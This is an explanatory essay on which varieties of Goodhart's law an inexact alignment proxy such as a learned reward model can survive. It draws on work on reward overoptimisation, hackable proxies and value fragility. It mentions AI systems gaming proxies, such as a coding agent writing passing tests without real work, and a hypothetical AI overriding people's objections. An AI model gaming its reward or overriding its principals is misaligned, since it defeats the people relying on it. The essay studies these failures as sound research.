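# Which kinds of Goodhart's law an inexact alignment proxy can survive

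## The four varieties and how a proxy survives or fails

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who uses it for control. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).

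Goodhart's law matters for artificial intelligence because developers can rarely write down what they want from a system, so they train it against a stand-in. This is often a reward model, a network that has learned from people's judgements to score outputs. The system then learns to produce outputs with high scores. The true goal, V, is a number for each possible outcome that represents what the developers actually want. The score is the proxy, U, and the error is X = U − V, so U = V + X. If a reward model gives 8 to a long, assured and mistaken answer that deserves 3, the error on that answer is 5. A search for high U can find outcomes where V is high or outcomes where X is high, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

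### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each mechanism a simple model and split some of them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Garrabrant's running example uses height as a proxy for basketball skill.

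Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. It is modeled as U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the true goal and X is normally distributed noise. Selecting for high U selects partly for high V and partly for high X, so the chosen outcome has a lower V than its U suggests. Under this model, outcomes with high U still have higher V than average. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, and Garrabrant calls it by far the most benign of the four varieties.

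Extremal Goodhart arises because very high values of the proxy U may occur only in circumstances unlike the ordinary ones in which people saw U and the goal V go together. Height usually goes with basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and would have struggled to play at all. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. First, the proxy may simplify the true relation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve whose higher-order terms are too small to notice in the data. Selection then pushes into the region where those terms dominate. Second, the relation itself may change beyond some threshold a, so that V = U + x up to a and V = U + y above it.

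Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises U by a route that does not pass through V. The two may correlate because V causes U or because something else causes both, and in either case raising U can leave V unchanged. In the basketball example, skill is now the proxy and height is the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where someone can intervene: a shared cause, an intermediate step between goal and measure, or the measure itself, as when a teacher changes the grades but nobody has learned more.

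Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with a different goal, W. Once the first party selects by U, that agent gains by making high U coincide with high W, which weakens the relationship between U and V. For example, aspiring professional players might lie about their height. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent knows which proxy the first party will use and selects first, on a quantity that involves the error X. The first party's later selection for U then favours outcomes that suit the agent. In another model, the first party pays the agent for U. Manheim and Garrabrant name this model after a possibly legendary bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed the snakes.

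### Selection and intervention

A scout who picks the tallest of a thousand applicants is selecting, since this leaves their height and skill unchanged, while a scout who hands out platform shoes is intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a threshold that admits only states of the world where the proxy U is above some value c. Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal failures, but the causal failure requires someone to change a state. Garrabrant's test for a causal failure is whether it disappears when one samples a world where U happens to be high instead of making U high. For example, practicing basketball doesn't make a person taller, but a skilled player sampled at random will probably be tall. An adversary can use either selection or intervention.

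The distinction carries over to AI systems, though imperfectly. Best-of-n is pure selection, since it draws n candidate outputs from the system's ordinary behaviour, called the base distribution, and keeps the one with the highest U. Reinforcement learning changes the system step by step so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent, and after many steps it may produce outputs that the base distribution would practically never yield. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of both methods, illustrates causal Goodhart with answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to score length, and optimisation then yields longer answers that are no better. By Garrabrant's test, this should happen only where the method itself lengthens answers, because the longest of a hundred ordinary answers should still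 be, on average, one of the more informative ones.

### Optimisation strength

A claim that a proxy works should state how hard the proxy has been optimised. For best-of-n, the simplest measure is n. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general measure, the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that the optimiser ranks at least as high as the one it reached. An outcome in the top thousandth represents about ten bits. Since the best of n random candidates typically lands in about the top 1/n, best-of-n exerts about log₂ n bits. These bits measure how hard U has been optimised, not how much V increases as a result.

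The number of bits also depends on what one takes as the unoptimised state. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, assumes a default distribution that can represent either doing nothing or taking some default action. The measure also doesn't account for effort, as one commenter objected to Yudkowsky. A lucky guess and a year of search get the same number of bits if they reach the same outcome.

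Research on language models mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised distribution of behaviour has moved from the base distribution. It is the average, over outputs of the optimised system, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n the standard formula is

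KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let q be the fraction of base outputs that a candidate beats on U. For a single random draw, q is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n candidates, q has density n·qⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all fall below it. The log of the ratio of the second density to the first is log n + (n − 1) log q. For the winner, log q averages −1/n, so the log ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

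| Candidates (n) | Bits (log₂ n) | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 |

The last two rows correspond to experiments. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then used it to predict the results at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, before seeing them. Drawing sixty times as many samples added about four nats. Reaching 20 nats by this method would require more than a billion candidates for each prompt.

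*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound on the true KL divergence. The gap can be large. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, best-of-n sampling returns that answer for every n, so the true KL is zero while the formula keeps growing with n.

KL is useful for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method, but not across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the true score and to damage it. (They used a large "gold" reward model as V because human labels cost too much.) Best-of-n searches close to the initial system, and its KL grows with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL also counts changes in behaviour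 that have nothing to do with the score, such as a switch of spelling conventions, which raise neither U nor V. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted V against U itself, the two methods looked more alike, but reinforcement learning still began with a wider gap between proxy and goal and later peaked at a higher V. A finding that a reward model is safe up to 10 nats under one method therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

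### What survival means

A proxy survives a given optimisation strength if optimising it that hard leaves V no lower than optimising it less would. Suppose V averages 0 without optimisation, 1.0 at best-of-10, 1.4 at best-of-100 and 1.2 at best-of-1,000. Judged only on these strengths, the proxy survives best-of-10 and best-of-100 but fails at best-of-1,000, even though V is still higher there than without optimisation. A proxy can survive even if U predicts V inaccurately. If the winner at best-of-100 has a U of 5 and a V of 1.4, the proxy still survives at that strength, although U greatly overstates V.

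This fits the usual vocabulary of machine learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes overoptimisation as the regime in which the true reward strictly falls as the proxy reward rises, and a proxy stops surviving where that regime first begins. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead defines a failure as a case where V falls short of what people expected and they see, on learning this, that they should have intervened differently. Inflated scores alone would not count as a failure under this definition either.

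Whether a proxy survives has to be judged at a given strength of optimisation, because requiring it to survive any amount is too strict. As Aouad and colleagues recount, Joar Skalse and co-authors defined an "unhackable" proxy in 2022 and found that, trivial cases aside, such a proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true goal does. John Wentworth's "True Names", mathematical formulations robust enough to keep working as intended under strong optimisation, set a roughly as demanding standard. A learned reward model can at best be expected to survive up to some strength of optimisation.

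Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four grades of result in the limit of unbounded optimisation. They model optimisation as discarding every outcome whose U is below a threshold u, then raising u towards the highest value U can take. E(u) is the average V among the remaining outcomes, and ρ(u) is the correlation between U and V among them.

| Grade | In plain words | Formal condition as u rises |
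|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | U stays informative and V goes to its maximum | Beyond some threshold ρ(u) > 0, and E(u) tends to the highest possible V |
| Benign | U stops being informative among the top outcomes, yet V still goes to its maximum | ρ(u) tends to 0, and E(u) tends to the highest possible V |
| Weak | V stays short of its maximum however far the optimisation goes | Beyond some threshold, E(u) stays below a fixed level that is lower than the highest possible V |
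| Strong | V falls to its minimum | E(u) tends to the lowest possible V |

The conditions overlap as written. A correlation that stays positive while shrinking to zero meets both of the first two, and a V that falls to its minimum also meets the condition for "weak". The terms have also changed meaning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who introduced the weak and strong grades, used "weak" to mean that further optimisation is useless and "strong" to mean that it is harmful, with U and V negatively correlated among the top outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) still uses the terms in that older sense, which is more relevant to whether a proxy survives. In the newer sense, "weak" covers both a V that rises to a plateau, where the proxy survives, and a V that rises, then falls and settles at an intermediate level, where it does not.

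Which grade applies depends largely on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, and on how error and goal depend on each other. The grades describe the limit of optimization, which no actual search reaches. Best-of-60,000, for example, corresponds to keeping roughly the top 0.002 per cent of outputs. A proxy that would end in the strong grade may therefore survive every search run on it, if V starts to fall late enough. V may also fall temporarily under a proxy that has no Goodhart effects in the limit.

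### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reader's response to Garrabrant's post, argues that the adversarial category seems too broad to be useful and that it is defined in terms of agents, while the others are defined statistically. Mixing definitions makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The writer has partly retreated, granting that the phenomenon may not fit any single formalism and that "adversarial" is worth keeping if someone subdivides it, for example by separating agents that corrupt the information people use to judge them from agents that follow badly designed incentives. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had said from the start that this category was the least clear. He later argued that every failure with several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor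 coordination.

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) takes the same thought further and separates the mechanisms from the processes that trigger them. The mechanisms include regressional error, extremal error, and changes to the causal structure of the environment. The process is "naive" when a system honestly pursuing the proxy runs into a mechanism, and "adversarial" when an agent with another goal exploits one. This arrangement seems tidier. It also suggests that an adversary may be able to defeat a proxy by searching for errors already present, without needing a new kind of error.

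The objection to "regressional" goes deeper. If skill rises with height all the way up, so that seven-footers on average outplay people of 6′3″, then height is as good a measure at the top as it is lower down. Choosing by height will miss the best player even though the measure has not collapsed. The correlation does drop within the tallest group, as conceded in the post, but narrowing a variable's range usually has that effect. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the objection historical support by applying the law to regularities that are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Garrabrant himself names the adversarial variety as the primary mechanism behind the original law, and Goodhart's later work supports this emphasis. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model agents who manipulate, at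 a cost, the inputs of a prediction model they face. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what earlier writers discussed. The objection seems right about the history, but noise still matters for alignment because every learned proxy contains some.

Use of the labels has also drifted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies them to coding agents, calls a failure regressional when the correlation between proxy and goal degrades under optimisation pressure. Its example is an instruction to make code fast, which produces fast but unmaintainable code when optimised hard. Under Garrabrant's definitions, that would be closer to extremal Goodhart. The paper also offers a fair candidate for causal Goodhart, of which Garrabrant could think of no good AI example. In it, a language model writes passing unit tests without the development effort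 that normally accompanies them. This fits because tests are a symptom of good code and do not cause it.

As Garrabrant defines them, the four varieties differ in where the error comes from, and so quite possibly in how fast it grows as a search becomes more selective. Which of them can an inexact proxy survive, and up to what strength of optimisation?

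## The case that strong optimisation needs exact definitions

On the strictest view, an inexact proxy survives only weak optimisation, and strong optimisation requires a definition that captures the goal itself. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues for this view in *Why Agent Foundations?*, starting from a simple plan for an aligned AI in which people label plans or outcomes as good or bad and developers train a system to produce the good ones. This plan relies on a proxy in two places. The labels are a proxy because people sometimes approve of bad things, and training then favours whatever looks good to them. The trained system's goal is also a proxy, because it may match the labels during training and depart from them elsewhere. Wentworth compares this to human evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced people who use condoms.

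Wentworth grants that such a system would behave roughly well in conditions similar to its training. His concern is strong optimisation, which he illustrates with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel.

The nail story is mainly a case of adversarial Goodhart, as in the cobra model, because the factory wants a reward that the planners base on U. A program with no goals of its own could produce the same tiny nails by searching for the design that yields the most nails per tonne of steel. That would be extremal Goodhart, because a high count correlates with usefulness only among nails of ordinary size.

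Nail makers are under intense pressure to cut costs, yet they make good nails without anyone having written down an exact definition of a good nail. Wentworth credits competitive markets and reputation, which solved the problem long before anyone described them mathematically. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, and that a misaligned AI may look fine until it is too late to correct. His position doesn't require anyone to write out human values in full, because he also accepts a "pointer" to them, meaning something that could generate the right definition automatically, as an efficient market generates a standard for nails.

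### The radio leak

Wentworth's example of a definition that does hold up comes from secure electronics. Engineers want a device whose stray radio signal reveals nothing about its internal signals. If they design it so that the two have zero correlation, a clever eavesdropper can still extract information using higher-order statistics.

For example, let the internal signal S be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal R be S multiplied by 1 or −1, depending on a fair coin toss. S, R and the product S × R all average zero, so the correlation between S and R is exactly zero. But R always has the same size as S, so an eavesdropper who receives 0 knows that S is 0, and one who receives 1 or −1 knows that it isn't. This raises the chance that the eavesdropper's best guess at S is right from one in three to two in three. The dependence appears in a fourth-order statistic, the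 average of S²R², which is 2/3 here and would be 4/9 if the signals were independent.

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning R reduces uncertainty about S:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. Before the leak, H(S) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Afterwards, no uncertainty remains a third of the time and one bit remains otherwise, which averages 0.667 bits. The leak therefore carries 0.918 bits despite its zero correlation.

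If the mutual information were zero, every value of R would leave the probabilities of S unchanged, so no calculation on R could help the eavesdropper, however strong the search. Wentworth calls a definition with this property a True Name. The failure of the correlation test is adversarial Goodhart, even though the eavesdropper only searches for an existing error and does not change the device.

### Is zero mutual information attainable?

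A commenter on the post, TLW, objected that nobody can build or confirm a device with exactly zero mutual information. Gravity alone correlates any two objects to some extent, and a finite sample can't establish independence. TLW's example is two fair, independent coins that each happen to land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those three tosses is 0.918 bits, the same as in the real leak above.

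Wentworth answered that approximation is harmless if it generalises. He added that engineers can design systems where mutual information is close to zero even though it is hard to compute in general, just as programmers can avoid infinite loops even though no general method can decide whether a program halts. TLW replied that programmers can read their code, whereas people know physical systems only through limited observation. Another commenter suggested that a thick enough lead wall would bring the leak within tolerance, at least if there were no intelligent and resourceful adversary. TLW pointed out that the example was about such an adversary.

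Wentworth's argument seems stronger, because low mutual information limits what any adversary can learn. If each transmission leaks a thousandth of a bit about a fixed 128-bit key, with independent noise each time, an eavesdropper needs at least 128,000 transmissions to recover the key with certainty, however good the analysis. Low correlation does not set such a limit, since even zero correlation allowed a leak of 0.918 bits.

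A more damaging objection in the comments is that two signals can have zero mutual information with each other and still reveal a secret when someone combines them. Suppose the key is one random bit, the device's electricity use is another, and the leaked radio signal is 1 when those two bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use reveals anything about the key on its own, but together they reveal it completely. The engineers could require zero mutual information between the key and everything the eavesdropper observes, taken together, but they would then need a complete list of what the eavesdropper can observe, which no formula provides. A True Name therefore rules out clever uses of only those channels that the engineers have considered.

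Wentworth originally described a True Name as a "sufficiently precise" mathematical formulation. Garrabrant commented that precision seemed far from the important feature, and that True Names seem "anti-precise" in the sense in which precision is the opposite of generality. Wentworth agreed and changed "precise" to "robust". He also accepted that robustness to optimisation does not fully capture the idea, though it might be a sufficient condition. The radio example supports Garrabrant, since "zero correlation" is as precise a requirement as "zero mutual information" but fails because it concerns the wrong quantity. On this view, strong optimisation needs a definition of the right thing, though a system may not need to meet that definition exactly.

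In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth uses Newton to illustrate how to recognise the right definition. Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and could trust the concepts once they fitted the relation F = ma. If a concept is wrong, Wentworth expects theorems about it to need many assumptions and prove little. This test is reasonable for physical quantities, but it's less clear what relation would play the role of F = ma for human values.

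### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supports the argument with a formal model. A state of the world is a list of features, and V rises with every feature. U rises with each feature it includes but leaves out at least one. Resources are limited, so the features can't all increase without end, and each has a minimum value. A robot changes the state continuously to raise U, and eventually reaches the highest possible U or gets arbitrarily close to it.

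They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that U includes, increasing U further.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical critique of the model, gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where V = x + y and U = x. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. V reaches its maximum of 6.64 at x = y = 3.32. The table shows one path the robot could take from x = y = 2, using spare resources first and then sacrificing beauty.

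| Stage | x (and U) | y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2 | 4.00 |
| No spare resources left | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Beauty halved | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty at its floor | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The robot lowers beauty by two points to gain the last quarter-point of U. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would push it there, x would still be only 4.32, and V would drop to about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. Optimising the proxy can drive V below any chosen level if an omitted feature has a low enough floor and the problem satisfies a compactness condition, which loosely means that moving far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or very bad. They illustrate the result with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V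 eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of these the proxy includes.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a floor may prevent the damage. In the table, V ends at 4.25, above its starting value of 4, although the proxy still fails to survive on that path because stopping earlier would have left V at 6. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any V with a lower limit. Squeezing V into the range from 0 to 1 can preserve its ranking of states. Compactness then fails, but maximising U still leads to the same bad state.

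Neth proposes "Actual Balance" in its place, which holds if some omitted feature is now above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Fully optimising U then leads to a state worse than the starting one. A start at x = y = 3, where V is 6, satisfies the condition because no state without beauty has a V above 4.25. Actual Balance seems to explain better when omitting a feature does harm, but like the original theorem it describes only the end state and not the rate of decline.

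The example is a case of extremal Goodhart, because U and V rise together at first and diverge only near the limit of what the resources allow. By Garrabrant's test, it isn't causal Goodhart, because sampling states instead of changing them wouldn't help when the only possible state with x at 4.25 has no beauty in it.

Neth also notes that leaving features out is only one way for a proxy to be wrong. A proxy may include every feature but give some of them the wrong weight. In the same example, if U counts beauty at half its true weight, full optimisation leaves V at 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. At a tenth of its true weight, V is 5.05, and lowering the floor makes no difference. These results depend on each further increase in a feature using more resources than the last. If the robot could always trade one feature for another at a fixed rate, even a slight error in the weights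 could send all the resources to the wrong one. Still, the theorem is about proxies that leave features out, and it doesn't follow that every imprecise proxy fails in the same way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also don't conclude that designers need a complete definition. They recommend that people update the proxy as the system runs, or that the system leave the omitted features unchanged. Neth replies that the update rule with the strongest guarantee requires people to measure every feature and its effect on V, and that people use proxies because they can't make those measurements.

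Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* makes a similar claim about human values as a whole. He imagines a mind that has almost all of them but lacks boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. He claims that more than one "single blow" could destroy all value, but not that every omission would.

This claim depends on how the parts of V combine. With V = x + y, losing all beauty reduces V from 6.64 to 4.25. If V were x × y, the best possible value would be about 11 and the same loss would reduce it to zero. Fragility therefore requires that some values can't make up for the absence of others. The boredom example makes this plausible for variety of experience, but most of the supporting argument is in Yudkowsky's earlier writing.

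### How rare unhackable proxies are

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy can be safe for any optimiser, whatever route it takes. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

U(π) < U(π′) and V(π) > V(π′),

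where U(π) and V(π) are the average totals that policy π earns. A move from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't partly clean a room, because ignoring the kitchen can at most cancel out a gain of one room elsewhere. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

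The safe version is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, so that U and V are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, which gives a U of 0.9 and a V of 1.9. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, U, even though the second does better on the goal, V.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary policies, an unhackable proxy U must rank policies exactly as V does unless U or V is constant. Stationary policies choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Each reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If U and V point in different directions, some small step raises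 one and lowers the other, and any set of policies with "volume" in this space contains such a step. Restricting the set to policies that are close to the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, leaves enough volume for the result to hold. On a finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, however, every V has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to V.

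The theorem gives the strict position only limited support, because it shows that a harmful step exists but not that an optimiser will take it or that the harm will be large. In the randomised example, fully optimising the proxy still gets the attic and bedroom cleaned every time, so V ends at 2 or more. The definition also counts policies with a low U and a high V. Skalse and colleagues concede that this may be too strict, since a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. They suggest ignoring small reversals or weighting each by how likely the optimiser is to encounter it. Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend training policies on them only in controlled settings and checking the results before deployment.

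*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later rejected the definition as clearly too restrictive, because a useful account should separate reasonable proxies from ones unrelated to the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) kept the definition but applied it to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the learned reward. This version tests only whether the optimised policy is worse than the reference policy, and an inexact proxy can pass that test.

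### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a more general reason to expect failure. A search for high U also selects for large errors, and a more powerful optimiser finds smaller flaws because it searches more possibilities. Garrabrant's taxonomy developed from an attempt, in the post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, to separate the mechanisms behind this curse.

One of Yudkowsky's examples involves ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate selects a bad one about nine times in ten and gives an average V of about −$17, whereas a random choice would average −$5. The errors are pure noise that averages zero for every action, but the proxy fails because the noise is much larger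 for the bad actions.

Yudkowsky argues that having the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate of its real target, and stay cautious while it is unsure, does not solve the problem. Someone still has to define that target, and the curse applies to any error in the definition. Suppose developers define the target in terms of human brains. An AI that knows little about brains will treat people's protests as evidence about what it should do. Once it has scanned a brain in detail, it no longer needs that evidence, and if the definition favours giving people heroin, it will do so despite their objections. This is probably the best argument for exactness in Yudkowsky's essay, because it applies to methods meant to make exactness unnecessary.

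But the curse doesn't always apply. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximising U raises V by no more than maximising V would, is trivially true. The second, that V must eventually fall, doesn't hold for every pair of U and V. Yudkowsky himself writes that nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse, and he offers a counterexample. If U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest U is the best available strategy for getting a high V, and will probably find a very high V.

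## The case that approximate concepts are enough if they generalise

Wentworth himself gave the main argument against requiring exactness in the comments under his post. If a proxy is close to the goal everywhere, maximising it gives a result close to the best possible. Suppose that the proxy U differs from the goal V by at most ε, the uniform error, on every outcome the search could reach. Let a be the outcome with the highest V, and b the outcome with the highest U, which the search picks.

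First, U can underrate a by at most ε, so U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε. Since b has the highest score of all, U(b) is at least V(a) − ε too. Second, U can overrate b by at most ε, so V(b) ≥ U(b) − ε. Together these give

V(b) ≥ V(a) − 2ε.

Suppose V runs from 0 to 100, ε is 2 and the best outcome is worth 90. The best outcome scores at least 88, so the top-scoring outcome also scores at least 88 and is worth at least 86. The loss can be nearly four points, for example if the best outcome scores 88 and an outcome worth 86.1 scores 88.1.

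The proof doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so the limit is the same for ten outcomes as for ten trillion. It also applies when a search is extended, so adding 900 candidates to a best-of-100 search can lower the winner's V by at most 2ε. A proxy with a small uniform error may therefore fail to survive in the strict sense, because V can fall, but no amount of optimisation can make it fall far.

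The proof also shows that the loss is never more than X(b) − X(a), the error on the chosen outcome minus the error on the best one. Overrating every outcome by ten points therefore causes no loss. Underrating a terrible outcome is also harmless, since the search wouldn't have picked it anyway. A large loss requires U to overrate some inferior outcome by much more than it overrates the best one.

Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. *Why Agent Foundations?* makes a similar point in an aside, where a True Name is a formulation that generalises as intended and optimisation pushes things into new conditions. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he doesn't mean aligning a superintelligence with exact human values. His standard is far lower, an AI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone, and he thinks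 current techniques are not on course to meet even that. The dispute is therefore less about exactness than about where a learned proxy has large errors and whether optimisation will reach them.

TLW, the commenter who had objected to the radio example, was not satisfied and pointed out that some quantities are provably hard even to approximate. The bound explains why a close approximation would help, but not how to find one or check that it is close. However, a small uniform error is sufficient but not necessary. In Yudkowsky's example of a joint normal distribution, the error has no upper limit, and choosing the highest U still works well.

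### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually measure average error by comparing U with V on a sample of outcomes. If there are a million options and the errors average 0.001 in size, their sizes add up to 1,000, but you can't tell from the average how that total is distributed across the options.

| Options misrated | Error on each | Average error | Largest possible loss from maximising U |
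|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

In the last row, a worthless option might score 1,000 while every other option is rated correctly at 10 or less. A full search will choose the worthless one. A tester who checks a thousand options at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it. Because the option is so rare, a weak search will probably miss it too, which is one reason to limit the search.

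Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) turn this into a set of theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent until its goal passes some test of similarity to human values, and the agent then optimises the world without limit. They call a proxy catastrophic if this optimisation drives V to its lowest possible value, whatever method the agent uses.

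Their first test limits the share of states on which U and V disagree. Both run from 0 to 1. If people give no state a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass any version of the test that allows even one mistake. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but rates the crash at 1 is right about three of the four settings, yet an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy with the same flaw could be wrong about fewer than one in a million.

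The result is milder if people regard several states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then misrate all of those as well, because otherwise some methods of optimisation would end up in one of them. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and people assign at least three different values overall, a proxy must be wrong on at least 101 states to be catastrophic. A proxy with fewer errors can still rate the worst state as highly as the perfect ones, and the outcome then depends on how the agent chooses between them.

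For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues use a looser test, in which the probability that U differs from V by more than a tolerance α must be below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes this test. They build one by adding a spike to V at its lowest point, tall enough to become the proxy's maximum and thin enough that sampling will almost never land on it.

A limit on the uniform error, the largest gap between the proxy and the true objective, would exclude such a spike. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, accepts that tightening this limit filters out the worst proxies. But it argues that guaranteeing the limit everywhere is infeasible, because a change in one tiny region can drastically alter the largest gap.

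These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say they don't show how likely training is to produce one. They describe their spike as not particularly natural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Learning methods tend to favour simple functions, but this doesn't establish that training would rarely add a spike at exactly the worst place. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and the choice of language can make the calculated probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small. Developers can therefore learn little about the typical case from the worst case. Gao and colleagues did find harmful errors outside constructed examples, when they optimised against learned reward models.

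Another of their results concerns proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it differently. A restaurant agent might care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients cost more, so it has to trade one against the other, and optimising some proxies that rise with both will still sacrifice satisfaction entirely. But optimising such proxies leads only to states where no feature can rise without another falling, so V can fall no lower than its value in the worst of these states. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, that value is 4.25, compared with a best possible 6.64. Including every feature therefore helps, but how much depends on how bad the extreme compromises are.

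### How far value falls when a goal is slightly wrong

Yudkowsky has claimed that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value it produced would fall off rapidly. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to reconstruct an argument for this from extremal Goodhart. Two similar goals, U and V, may be correlated within a limited range of outcomes, but extreme optimisation of U searches a far larger range, where the correlation may break down. Knowing that U is very high would then tell us nothing about V, so the expected V would be that of a random outcome. Since a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people, the result would be worth almost nothing too.

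Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight and needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. He also reports an objection from Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different", such as removing boredom or consciousness from human values altogether. A system that somewhat misjudges how much variety people want has made a different kind of mistake, and it's not obvious that the result would be nearly as bad.

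Part of the disagreement comes from the word "slightly". Two goals can differ by one character, a minus in place of a plus, and rank every outcome in opposite order. If "slightly" means an error that is small for every outcome, the 2ε bound implies that no goal is fragile, but if it means a small average error, the spike construction shows that almost any goal can be. The claim that human values are fragile is therefore incomplete without some account of the errors that training makes.

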